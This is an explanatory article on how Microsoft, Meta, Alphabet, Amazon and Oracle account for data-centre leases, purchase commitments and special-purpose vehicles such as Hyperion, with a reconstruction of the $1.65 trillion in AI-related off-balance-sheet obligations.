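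A longer building life has this effect because a lease that covers the "major part" of a building's remaining economic life is a finance lease. ASC 842 does not define "major part", but it gives 75% as a reasonable threshold. If a new data centre has a life of 15 years, any lease of more than about 11 years passes that threshold. If its life is 25 years, the lease has to be almost 19 years long to pass. A 15-year lease used to cover the building's entire life and now covers 60% of it, so it becomes an operating lease unless it meets one of the other conditions for a finance lease. Microsoft did not give its own threshold on the call, but leases of between 11 and 19 years are most likely to have moved from finance to operating.

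Companies classify a lease when it begins, not when they sign it, which is why the change could affect the 2026 forecast so quickly. Even leases that Microsoft signed years ago fall under the new estimate if they begin after 1 July 2026. Leases that had already begun generally keep their old classification.

Microsoft attributed the longer lives to its operating history and how it expects to use the buildings. This is plausible for the buildings themselves, which can outlast several generations of chips. But BTW Media points out that a useful life is an estimate and does not guarantee that a site will stay productive for 25 years. For a building that Microsoft owns, the new estimate also spreads the cost over a longer period. Annual depreciation on a $1 billion building with no resale value would fall from $67 million to $40 million. Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income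 in fiscal 2027.

The shift to operating leases makes some of Microsoft's other results look worse. In the example, an operating lease reduces operating income by $100 million a year, while a finance lease reduces it by only the $69 million write-down, because Microsoft reports the interest further down the income statement. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash paid for property and equipment, falls by the full rent on an operating lease but only by the interest on a finance lease, because repayments of the liability count as financing. So the shift lowers reported capital spending when a lease begins but also lowers free cash flow in the years that follow. That makes it a poor way to make the accounts look better overall, though it does make capital spending a less useful measure of how much Microsoft is building.

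李 (2026), in *微软电话会*, reports that Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for calendar 2026 again in October, to about $170 billion, this time because capacity from outside providers was late. Some of that spending moved into the first half of 2027. Reclassifying leases therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the $20 billion fall since April, and delays accounted for the rest. Microsoft still had new finance leases after the change. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, puts them at $7.4 billion for July to September, more than in the quarter before the change.

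### Renewals that may never count

The notes and the balance sheet can both leave out rent that a company will probably pay. US data-centre leases have historically run for 10 to 15 years. According to the Moody's report that Lichtenberg describes, the big technology companies now want shorter initial terms with options to renew, because AI hardware typically has a useful life of four to six years.

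A company includes a renewal period in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. ASC 842 does not attach a percentage to this phrase, but Moody's takes it to mean a chance of more than 70%. A company that thought it had a 60% chance of renewing would therefore leave out all the rent for the renewal period, rather than include 60% of it.

Suppose the company in the earlier example negotiates a five-year lease with two five-year renewal options, again at $100 million a year. If neither renewal is reasonably certain, it discloses $500 million before commencement instead of $1.5 billion, and at commencement it records a liability of $433 million instead of $1.04 billion. If it uses both options, deciding on each a year before the current term ends, it will pay the full $1.5 billion over 15 years, but its recorded liability will never be much more than $500 million.

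A five-year lease is also more likely to be an operating lease, since it covers only a fifth of a building's 25-year life. A company like Microsoft would then leave it out of capital expenditure as well.

Excluding uncertain renewals is reasonable because the company has no duty to renew, and the right to leave a data centre it no longer needs is valuable. A company with a five-year lease is less exposed to a fall in AI demand than one with a 15-year lease, and its accounts should show that. Moody's is concerned that the future of AI is so hard to predict that companies can justifiably say they are not reasonably certain to renew, even when renewal is likely. Landlords still need security before they will build, and often get it through a guarantee from the tenant. If leaving would trigger a large payment under the guarantee, the option to leave is worth less than the short lease term suggests.

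The same test can also increase the disclosed amount. Alphabet's $42.6 billion of leases not yet commenced in the third quarter of 2025 included the price of a purchase option that the company was reasonably certain to exercise. Part of that total was therefore a purchase price rather than rent.

### The international rule

Companies in many other countries follow IFRS 16, the international lease standard. FASB and the International Accounting Standards Board developed their lease standards together but could not agree on every point. Deloitte's *FASB’s New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet* shows that both standards have a tenant record its asset and liability at commencement. The five companies' unopened data centres would therefore also be off the balance sheet under IFRS.

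Microsoft's forecast would be different under IFRS. EY notes that tenants do not classify leases under those rules. They account for nearly all of them roughly as US companies account for finance leases, so a longer building life could not move a lease from one class to another.

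## Joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and the disclosure rules made after Enron

The landlord of a data centre is usually an independent operator, but in some recent deals it is a company that the tenant helped create for a single site. This special-purpose vehicle (SPV) raises the money, builds and owns the data centre, and rents it to the technology company. The borrowing stays off the technology company's balance sheet because the SPV is the borrower.

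In the common form that BIS describes, a group of investors puts in equity, and the vehicle raises private debt from credit funds and other institutions. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or capacity contract, and may add guarantees. The vehicle uses the rent to service its debt, so the lenders rely heavily on the technology company's credit. This is why BIS economists called the practice shadow borrowing.

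Oracle has financed tens of billions of dollars of data centres in similar ways, including a $38 billion package tied to its work with OpenAI, according to City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion through a comparable vehicle, with Nvidia chips as security. The best publicly documented deal is Hyperion, the Louisiana data centre that Meta is building with funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl Capital.

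### Who has to consolidate a vehicle

A company normally consolidates another company if it holds most of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls an SPV, because contracts determine much of what it will do before it starts operating. ASC 810, the US standard on consolidation, therefore has a separate test for variable interest entities (VIEs). Broadly, a VIE has too little equity to finance itself without further support, or its shareholders lack the usual powers and risks of owners.

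A VIE's "primary beneficiary" must consolidate it. Deep Quarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, a joint article by two accounting newsletters, quote the test from EY's guide. The primary beneficiary has both of these:

- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the VIE's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE

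The test has no numerical threshold. A company with a 20% stake can be the primary beneficiary, and it would then add all of the vehicle's assets and liabilities to its own balance sheet. A company exposed to most of a vehicle's losses could still leave the vehicle off its balance sheet if someone else makes the decisions that matter most.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta (2025) announced the venture on 21 October 2025. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Each side committed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, which is about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl and $5.4 billion for Meta. The budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, so the AI servers would be an additional cost.

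Meta contributed land and buildings it had already begun constructing, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. For Blue Owl's funds to own 80% and Meta 20%, Meta's contribution must have been worth about $4.75 billion, which would leave it with a stake of about $1.75 billion after the payment. Meta valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

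Most of Blue Owl's money is borrowed. A holding company called Beignet Investor, which owns the Blue Owl stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. That is more than Blue Owl's share of the costs, probably because the bonds also cover interest until Meta starts paying rent.

The rent begins in 2029. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for March 2026, puts the initial commitment at about $12.31 billion for four years, or just over $3 billion a year. Meta can renew the lease for a total of up to 20 years, which would cost about $62 billion if the rent stayed the same.

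Four years of rent would not repay $27.3 billion of bonds, so the bondholders needed protection in case Meta left early. Meta provided a residual value guarantee, which is a tenant's promise to pay the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed threshold when the tenant leaves. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, and the threshold starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time.

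Suppose Meta leaves the entire campus in 2033 and the threshold has fallen to $25 billion by then. If the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta pays $10 billion on top of the $12.31 billion of rent. If it is worth $26 billion, Meta pays nothing extra. A slump in demand for AI would make Meta more likely to leave and would also lower the value of the campus, which could increase the payment.

### Why the guarantee is not a liability

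A company that gives a guarantee normally records it at fair value at the outset. Moody's (2026) explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* that US rules make an exception for a residual value guarantee that is part of a lease. The tenant records a liability only if a payment is probable, which means the tenant is likely to leave and the property is likely to be worth less than the threshold. Meta judged that payments were not probable and recorded no liability.

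Together, this rule and the one on renewals can let Meta record neither the rent it would owe if it renews nor the payment it might owe under the guarantee if it leaves, even though it must do one or the other. Suppose Meta has a 60% chance of renewing. That is too low for it to include the later rent in its lease commitment, but the chance that it leaves is only 40%, so a guarantee payment isn't probable either.

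Moody's accepts that these judgements are reasonable, and that a guarantee may be worth little before the tenant takes over the property. But it complains that companies may not have to update investors for years, even if the expected payment grows. When Moody's assesses credit, it may therefore count its own estimate of the likely payments as part of a company's debt.

### Meta's reasons for not consolidating

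Meta concluded in its filing that "remarketing the data center campus" has the largest effect on the venture's economic performance. Remarketing means negotiating with future tenants and selling properties. Meta says it is not the primary beneficiary because it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect that performance.

The argument evidently depends on power, because Meta could hardly deny that it is exposed to significant losses. It puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, more than the whole development budget. That figure is the sum of its stake, its rent, its remaining contributions and the full guarantee, so Meta would lose that much only if the campus became worthless.

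Meta's position has some merit. As long as Meta is the tenant, the lease sets the rent, so what Meta runs on its servers should not change what the venture earns. The owners are mainly uncertain about what the campus will be worth to someone else. However, Meta also manages the construction and the property, and it alone decides whether to renew the lease. The Journal's report calls Meta's claim debatable because Meta knows how to run AI data centres and Blue Owl is a financier. In an earlier column, which Deep Quarry and McKenna summarise, the Journal's Jonathan Weil also doubted that a campus built for Meta's needs would suit other tenants.

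If Meta renews for the full 20 years, nobody will have to find another tenant until about 2049. Meta's argument is therefore most convincing if there is a real chance that it will leave early. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital-markets magazine, says that the accounting "sits uneasily with the economic risk" that bond investors assumed they were taking.

EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for material matters that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The Journal called the listing a red flag. Deep Quarry and McKenna point out that the auditing standard does not link the label to questionable accounting, and that EY neither said nor implied that Meta had been aggressive. They add that the label doesn't rule that out either. The label shows investors which judgement to examine.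 EY had not listed the matter in earlier years.

City AM reports that Meta is paying roughly $6.5 billion in extra financing costs to keep the borrowing off its balance sheet, but gives no source or calculation. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $325 million a year, or about 1.2% of $27 billion, which is a believable premium for borrowing through a vehicle. Meta also gets the right to leave after four years with a capped payment, which it would not have if it had sold the bonds itself, so the premium is not only for the accounting treatment.

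### What Hyperion adds to the $1.65 trillion

Meta's non-cancellable commitments and leases that have not yet commenced add up to Yamada's $420 billion figure for the company, so that figure cannot include the guarantee or the bonds. Adding the guarantee would raise it to about $449 billion, and adding Beignet's bonds instead would raise it to about $448 billion.

| Hyperion item, March 2026 | $ billion | In Nikkei Asia's figure for Meta? |
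|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 | Very probably |
| Meta's remaining contributions to the venture | about 3.3 | Unclear |
| Maximum guarantee payment | about 28 | No |
| Beignet Investor's bonds | 27.3 | No |
| Rent for 16 renewal years, if level | about 49 | Very probably not |

The first four years of rent should be among Meta's leases not yet commenced, which start between 2026 and 2036. This fits 倪's account of Yamada's article, which links the increase in hidden debt to Meta's long-term lease with the venture. The rent is about 3% of Meta's total and less than 1% of the $1.65 trillion.

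The evidence for the other four companies is less direct. It comes from Leung's reconstruction, which did not need to include any SPV borrowing. The Wire's *The Trillion Dollar Blind Spot in Big Tech's AI Boom* lists joint ventures alongside chip contracts and leases, so a reader could think the count included the ventures' own debts.

Adding every row of the table would overstate Meta's burden. Bondholders rely on the rent and the guarantee for repayment, so adding these to the bonds would count much of the same money twice.

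Consolidating the venture would lower Nikkei Asia's figure, because Meta would in effect be renting from itself and the $12.31 billion would disappear from its lease commitments. The venture's assets and liabilities would move onto Meta's balance sheet. It is less clear that the bonds would too, because Beignet, an owner of the venture, sold them. If Meta also had to consolidate Beignet, its long-term debt would rise from $58.75 billion to about $86 billion.

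Meta used the same structure again a week after Yamada's article, when it announced a venture with the investment manager BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). Development will cost about $14 billion. BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture, and $12.5 billion of debt covers part of their investment. Meta again has four-year leases that it can extend to 20 years, and the guarantee threshold starts at about $13 billion. Together, the two ventures involve almost $40 billion of debt and guarantees of up to $41 billion, none of which a count like Nikkei Asia's would include.

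### How far the Enron comparison holds

Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, used some SPVs to keep debt off its balance sheet. The rules then allowed a company to leave a vehicle off its balance sheet if independent investors controlled the vehicle and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. One Enron vehicle, Chewco, failed this test because Enron had backed part of the supposedly outside money. In November 2001, Enron corrected that and a similar failure, which added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000.

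Enron used other vehicles to hide losses. Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, ran partnerships that did business with the company. One of them backed a group of vehicles called the Raptors, which promised to compensate Enron if Enron's investments lost value. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares. In 2002 the Powers report, from an investigation by a committee of Enron's board, found that the Raptors had allowed the company to avoid reporting almost $1 billion of losses.

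Hyperion differs from Enron's vehicles. Outside investors own 80% of it, it is building a real data centre, and Meta disclosed the ownership, the leases and the guarantee when it announced the deal. The Next Web quotes the analyst Gil Luria as saying that "Enron's crime was hiding" its vehicles. The comparison with Enron is weaker still for most of the $1.65 trillion, because a company does not need a vehicle of its own to order chips from a supplier or lease a site from an independent operator.

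Two parts of the Enron case are still relevant. Enron published notes about its dealings with Fastow's partnerships, but readers could not work out from them what the deals were for. Enron had also promised to support some vehicles if its share price and credit rating fell, which is when it could least afford to. Meta's Hyperion guarantee could also fall due in bad times, but Meta is far better able to pay. Its operations generated $32.2 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than the maximum payment under the guarantee.

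### What changed after Enron

Section 401(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to make companies disclose all material off-balance-sheet transactions, arrangements and obligations, including contingent ones, in their annual and quarterly reports. Section 401(c) required a study of how companies used such arrangements. In their 2005 report on that study, SEC staff estimated that US-listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of future operating-lease payments off their balance sheets. They recommended a review of lease accounting, and FASB eventually issued ASC 842.

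FASB also tightened the consolidation rules in 2003 with Interpretation 46, which introduced the idea of a variable interest entity. The party that would bear most of the entity's expected losses had to consolidate it. If no party would bear most of the losses, whoever would receive most of the expected gains had to do so. After the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had to rescue vehicles they had kept off their balance sheets, FASB replaced this calculation with the present test of power and benefits.

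The newer test may have helped Meta, although it was meant to be harder to evade. The guarantee threshold starts above the cost of building the campus, so Meta could well bear most of the venture's expected losses. If so, the 2003 rule would have required Meta to consolidate the venture, regardless of who controlled the remarketing.

### The table that companies no longer have to publish

The SEC carried out section 401(a) in 2003 by amending Item 303 of Regulation S-K, its rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements. Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, the part of a filing in which executives explain the company's results and cash needs. The amendment required a separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements, including material interests in unconsolidated entities that lease property to the company, a description that fits Hyperion well.

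It also required most companies to include a table of contractual obligations in their annual reports. The rows were long-term debt, capital leases, operating leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities. The columns gave the total and the amounts due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years and after five years.

The table covered purchase obligations, defined broadly as enforceable and legally binding agreements that specified all significant terms, including quantity, price and approximate timing. Unlike the detailed part of ASC 440, the table was not limited to contracts that had helped to finance a supplier's facilities, so it included firm orders for chips.

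In November 2020 the SEC removed both the table and the separate section, reasoning that much of the information was already in the financial statements. Companies must still discuss off-balance-sheet arrangements and their material cash requirements from known contractual obligations, including the type of obligation and the relevant period, but they can choose the format. The rules became mandatory for financial years ending on or after 9 August 2021. The eightfold increase that Yamada reports came in the years that followed.

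Before the change, an analyst could take the purchase-obligation row from five annual reports, all of which used the same definition and time bands. Now the analyst has to search the notes and management's discussion, and decide whether one company's "contractual commitments" mean the same as another's "purchase commitments". The timing of payments is also less clear. Meta says how much of its $237.67 billion falls due in 2026 and 2027, but doesn't break down the remaining $147.8 billion by year. The old table would have split that amount into time bands.

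The table appeared only once a year, so analysts would not have had fresh figures for March 2026. It also had no separate row for leases not yet commenced, which make up about half of the $1.65 trillion. Restoring the table would help most with the purchase commitments.

### Inquiries and proposals in 2026

In a letter of 22 January, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for a formal investigation of AI debt. They addressed him as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, and wanted its AI working group to compel companies to provide data. The senators used Hyperion as an example and wrote that its structure "conceals the company's true financial condition". That wording is too strong, because Meta's filings disclose the deal's main terms. But the senators' wider concern was that losses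 could spread among lenders, a risk that the notes to one company's accounts cannot show.

In June, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Blackstone and three other investment firms about their data-centre holdings, according to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*. On 30 July the securities lawyer William Edick requested SEC records on the accounting for Meta's ventures and for a cloud venture between Google and Blackstone, including any letters in which the companies sought the SEC staff's view in advance. Such consultations are confidential, so investors do not know whether Meta had one.

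The SEC's accountants have emphasised judgement and disclosure. At a conference in December 2025, Ella Karafiat of the SEC said that data-centre deals could raise VIE questions and that companies needed to evaluate carefully who holds power over the course of the entity's life. Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant, said in May that a single deal could involve several accounting topics, which "reinforces the importance of clear disclosure" (Iacone, 2026, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*).

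FASB began researching data-centre investments, their financing and private credit in April, according to CFO Dive. The research could lead to changes in accounting standards, but CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026) described it as an initial phase with no timeline for deciding whether to go further. FASB's investor advisers discussed data-centre financing on 28 May, according to Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of IAC’s May 28 Meeting* (2026). The board has moved faster on private credit, voting on 13 May to start a project to improve disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit Disclosure Is Focus of Accounting Board Project* (2026). That project could give investors more information about the lenders to data-centre vehicles without changing what the tenants record.

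The SEC's broader agenda could leave analysts with less information. Its chair, Paul Atkins, explains in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that he has ordered a full review of the regulation because he thinks it produces too much immaterial information. In *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves*, the CHRO Association expected a proposal in the autumn to streamline disclosure by the largest companies.

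In May the SEC also proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. A company that chose this option would file one half-year report and one 10-K each year, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). On 1 September the law firm wrote that the rules had met considerable opposition, but that observers widely expected the SEC to finalise them soon. If Meta had reported every six months, it would not have made its March 2026 filing, and Yamada would have had to use figures from December 2025.

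## Rebuilding the $1.65 trillion from company filings

Nikkei Asia has not published a company-by-company breakdown of its $1.65 trillion, so any breakdown has to be reconstructed from company filings. Leung's two categories, leases not yet commenced and purchase commitments, are the obvious starting point because they add up to the total. Yamada gives separate figures only for Meta and Oracle. If the categories also match those figures, the method is probably right for the other three companies.

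### Meta and Oracle

In its 10-Q for 31 March 2026, Meta disclosed $182.88 billion of leases not yet commenced and $237.67 billion of non-cancellable commitments. These add up to $420.55 billion, consistent with Yamada's figure of "about $420 billion".

The match leaves out contingent cloud purchases of up to $14.72 billion and the roughly $24 billion of contracts Meta signed in April. Including them would bring Meta's total to about $459.3 billion. Excluding them is consistent with counting only firm obligations at the end of March, but it means Meta's figure was already too low on the day Meta filed it.

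Yamada gives Oracle's total as $273.3 billion at 31 May 2026, the date of its latest 10-K. The split between leases and purchases has to be calculated from Leung's totals. Leung found $821.4 billion of leases at the five companies. Filings from the other four show $561.4 billion of these, which leaves $260.0 billion for Oracle. If Yamada's figure for Oracle, like the one for Meta, consists of leases and purchase commitments, the remaining $13.3 billion is purchase commitments.

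Oracle's obligations would then be 95% leases, compared with 43% at Meta. This fits Oracle's practice of leasing its Stargate sites from outside operators. Oracle says substantially all of its additional lease commitments are for data centres, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer on the investment site Second Order.

Oracle's small figure for purchase commitments is more surprising, because the company buys a lot of equipment. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the 10-K, reports capital expenditure of $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026. Oracle expected a net cash outlay of roughly $70 billion in the following year. Most of that future spending must therefore be outside Nikkei Asia's count, probably because Oracle had not yet signed firm long-term contracts for it.

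### Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

Subtracting Meta and Oracle from Leung's total leaves about $956.8 billion for the other three companies.

Amazon is the easiest to check because it puts its commitments in one table. At 31 March, it had $106.3 billion of leases not yet commenced and $103.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, a total of $210.1 billion (Amazon, 2026). The table also lists $18.8 billion of "other commitments". Part of this could arguably be counted, because it includes rent and building work for leased sites under construction. But it also includes obligations already on the balance sheet, such as liabilities for media content.

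Microsoft reported $196.6 billion of leases not yet commenced, mostly for data centres. They were due to start between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2031 and run for one to 21 years. Microsoft's quarterly notes on leases and contingencies give no matching total for purchases. Leung used $142.1 billion of purchase and construction commitments from June 2025, which brings Microsoft's total to $338.7 billion.

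This may be what Yamada meant by "some estimates". An analyst who wants a March total for Microsoft has to estimate its purchases or carry forward the old figure. If the other amounts are right, the total rounds to $1.65 trillion only if Microsoft's purchases are between about $136 billion and $146 billion, so Nikkei Asia's number can't have been far from Leung's.

For Alphabet, the remaining company, the notes alone do not produce the required amount. Alphabet (2026) reported $75.6 billion of leases not yet commenced and $232.7 billion of purchase commitments, or $308.3 billion in total. With that figure, the three companies reach $857.1 billion and all five reach $1.55 trillion, about $100 billion less than Nikkei Asia's total.

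The gap probably arises because Alphabet's note covers only contracts with more than a year left to run. The note would exclude orders for servers due within a year, but a company may include them in a broader total in management's discussion of its cash needs. Leung notes that some of the disclosures in the $1.65 trillion include open purchase orders. To close the gap, Alphabet's purchases on the broader measure would have to be about $332.4 billion.

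Real Investment Advice's tally supports this. It puts Alphabet at about $408 billion, and subtracting the $75.6 billion of leases leaves the same $332.4 billion. The tally also offers a way to check Oracle's figure without relying on Yamada. Subtracting the purchases of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft from Leung's purchase total leaves about $13 billion for Oracle. Adding Oracle's $260 billion of leases gives about $273 billion, which matches Nikkei Asia's figure.

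Here is the full reconstruction. An asterisk marks an amount inferred from someone else's total.

| Company | Filing date | Leases not yet commenced ($ billion) | Purchase commitments ($ billion) | Sum ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 10-Q, 31 March 2026 | 182.9 | 237.7 | 420.6 |
| Alphabet | 10-Q, 31 March 2026 | 75.6 | 332.4* | 408.0* |
| Microsoft | 10-Q, 31 March 2026 (leases); 30 June 2025 (purchases) | 196.6 | 142.1 | 338.7 |
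| Oracle | 10-K, 31 May 2026 | 260.0* | 13.3* | 273.3 |
| Amazon | 10-Q, 31 March 2026 | 106.3 | 103.8 | 210.1 |
| Total | | 821.4 | 829.2 | 1,650.7 |

The columns may not add exactly because of rounding. The lease figures for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon come directly from their filings, as do the purchase figures for Meta and Amazon. These six amounts make up $902.9 billion, or 55% of the total. Microsoft's purchase figure comes from Leung's reading of an older filing. The Alphabet and Oracle amounts marked with asterisks are the least certain, although two separate tallies agree on them.

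### How much the total depends on what Nikkei Asia counted

Someone working from the same filings could reasonably have reached a different number. The next table changes one choice at a time.

| Change to the reconstruction | Five-company total ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,651 |
| Use only the purchase commitments in Alphabet's note | 1,551 |
| Add Alphabet's guarantees to energy suppliers' counterparties | 1,660 |
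| Add Meta's contingent cloud purchases | 1,665 |
| Add Amazon's "other commitments" | 1,670 |
| Add Meta's April contracts | 1,675 |
| Add Alphabet's commitments to fund other entities | 1,691 |

Under the guarantees, Alphabet would pay up to $9.0 billion if certain companies cannot pay for equipment they are ordering for Alphabet's future energy projects. The funding commitments are larger and less firm. Alphabet had promised $40.7 billion to entities it does not consolidate, but $30 billion of this depends on one private company reaching operational and financial milestones by 2030.

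Making all five additions would bring the total to about $1.76 trillion. An analyst's choices can therefore move the total by around 6% in either direction, and "about $1.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion" would fairly describe what the five companies had promised in these two categories. The exact match to $1.65 trillion is useful mainly because it shows how Nikkei Asia calculated the figure.

### Did the total grow eightfold?

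Leung's total for the same categories in fiscal 2022 was $206.3 billion, which fits the eightfold growth Nikkei Asia reported. This is a loose test, because any starting figure between about $194 billion and $220 billion would also round to eightfold. But it shows that Nikkei Asia did not create the growth by counting more kinds of contracts in 2026 than in 2022.

If Nikkei Asia used the same annual accounts as Leung, "four years" is less accurate than "eightfold". Fiscal 2022 ended in May 2022 for Oracle and June 2022 for Microsoft, but in December 2022 for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. For those three, the period to March 2026 is only three and a quarter years. An eightfold increase requires growth of about 68% a year over four years but about 90% a year over three and a quarter, so the companies' commitments grew faster than the headline suggests.

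Oracle accounts for some of the increase because it started from almost nothing. Yamada's figure of thirtyfold growth means that Oracle had at most $9.1 billion in off-balance-sheet liabilities in 2022. But Oracle alone doesn't explain the growth, since the other four companies' combined total also rose a little under sevenfold, from between $197 billion and $206 billion to $1.38 trillion.

The 2022 figure also gives a rough idea of how much of the total might have existed without the AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so few of the contracts in the $206 billion could have been a response to its release. If the companies' ordinary commitments had stayed at $206 billion, they would make up an eighth of the $1.65 trillion. The true share could be higher because the companies' other businesses have also grown, or lower if some of the 2022 contracts were for data centres that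 now run AI.

### AI and everything else

None of the five companies reports how much of its commitments is for AI. The lease figures come closest to measuring the build-out, since Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle describe their leases as mainly for data centres. Meta's are for data centres, colocations and network infrastructure. But data centres also run search engines, social networks, online shops and ordinary business software. Amazon does not specify in its table what its future leases are for, and it also needs warehouses for its deliveries.

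The purchase figures cover a wider mix of items. Amazon's unconditional purchase obligations include electricity, equipment, software licences, and films and other digital media. Alphabet's commitments include content licences and data-centre supplies, and Meta's include consumer hardware from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. A headline that attributes the whole $1.65 trillion to AI therefore overstates AI's share, although AI is very probably responsible for most of the increase since 2022.

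The companies also define purchase commitments differently, as *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out. Amazon leaves out open orders that support its normal operations and that it can generally cancel. When contract terms vary, it includes only the minimum quantity or price, or the penalty for ending the contract. If the broader Alphabet figure includes short-term orders, as seems likely, the reconstruction uses a wider definition for Alphabet than for Amazon. Alphabet's purchases are more than three times Amazon's in the table, but only slightly more than twice Amazon's on Alphabet's own narrower measure.

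### Payments from 2026 to the 2050s

The total adds a dollar due next month to a dollar due in 2045. Amazon shows how much this matters, because it splits both categories by year:

| Amazon, 31 March 2026 ($ billion) | Rest of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | 5.1 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 69.8 |
| Unconditional purchases | 19.1 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 45.7 |
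| Sum | 24.3 | 25.4 | 15.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 115.5 |

More than half of Amazon's $210.1 billion is due after 2030, and only 12% is due during the rest of 2026. About two-thirds of its lease payments are due after 2030, while a third of its payments for purchases are due by the end of 2027.

Meta's purchases follow a similar pattern, with 38% due by the end of 2027. Its leases can start as late as 2036 and run for up to 30 years, so some payments could fall in the 2050s or later. Alphabet expects to pay for most of its supply contracts and content licences by 2030, but some of its energy contracts require payments until 2047.

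Two companies with the same total can therefore face very different pressure on their cash. Oracle's total is almost entirely leases, so its payments are probably spread over many years. Alphabet's is mostly purchases, many of them due within five years. A chart ranking the five companies by total obligations would put Alphabet well ahead of Oracle but wouldn't show that much of Alphabet's total is due sooner.

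Sean writes that tenants make no lease payments until the landlord hands over the building. This is usually true, but Alphabet prepaid $634 million in the first quarter of 2026 on leases that had not yet commenced. That is less than 1% of its $75.6 billion of future leases.

### Figures up to eleven months apart

The reconstruction combines purchase commitments from June 2025 with leases and purchases from March and May 2026. The difference in dates matters because obligations grew quickly over this period. *Off balance sheet on the mind*, an article from the credit-market news service 9fin, puts Microsoft's leases not yet commenced at $92.7 billion in June 2025, and they had more than doubled by March 2026.

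If Microsoft's purchase commitments had grown at the same rate, they would have been about $301 billion in March, and the five-company total would have been about $1.81 trillion. There is no direct evidence that they did, but Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose from $6.9 billion to $22.6 billion over those nine months, which suggests that it was taking delivery of much more than before. Those deliveries could have come from old orders, but Microsoft was also signing leases on sites that it would have to fill with new servers.

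Microsoft's June 2025 figure also probably includes some orders that suppliers had delivered by the following March, which no longer belonged in the count. But new orders over that period likely exceeded deliveries, so the mismatch in dates probably makes the $1.65 trillion too low.

### Counting the same capacity twice

The five companies sometimes buy from each other. Meta's commitments include cloud capacity from other companies. EarningsBeat's *Amazon com Inc AMZN announced Q1 2026 earnings reporting* (2026), a summary of Amazon's results, mentions Meta's commitment to use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, the processor Amazon designs for its own data centres.

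Suppose Meta agrees to buy $10 billion of computing capacity from Amazon over five years. To supply it, Amazon signs a $2 billion lease on a building and orders $5 billion of servers. Meta reports a $10 billion commitment and Amazon reports $7 billion, so the deal adds $17 billion to a count like Nikkei Asia's. But Meta's $10 billion goes to Amazon, so only the $7 billion that Amazon pays its landlord and suppliers leaves the group of five companies.

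Meta owes Amazon $10 billion if Amazon delivers, and Amazon owes its suppliers $7 billion whether or not Meta pays. The $17 billion is a correct sum of each company's promises, but it overstates what the five companies together have promised to everyone else, which is what many readers would take a combined total to mean.

There is no double counting when one of the five buys from a cloud company outside the group. If Meta buys capacity from a smaller provider, the total includes Meta's promise to pay but not the provider's own leases and chip orders. Oracle's work for OpenAI isn't double counted either, because OpenAI is not one of the five. The total includes Oracle's leases but not OpenAI's promise to pay Oracle.

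The companies do not publish how much they have agreed to buy from one another, so outsiders cannot remove the overlap. It is probably too small to change the total much. Even if $100 billion of Meta's $237.7 billion of purchases were from the other four companies, the combined figure would fall by only 6%, to $1.55 trillion. The overlap could matter more if the companies keep renting capacity from each other at the pace of early 2026.

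### The total since March

Yamada warned that the figures might rise, but this understated the growth that followed. Meta's and Alphabet's filings for the next two quarters show increases that would once have been large for all five companies combined.

| $ billion | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: leases not yet commenced | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Meta: purchase commitments | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |
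| Meta: sum | 420.6 | 628.3 | 810.2 |
| Alphabet: leases not yet commenced | 75.6 | about 99* | 152 |
| Alphabet: purchase commitments | about 332* | about 800* | 924 |
| Alphabet: sum | about 408* | about 900* | 1,076 |

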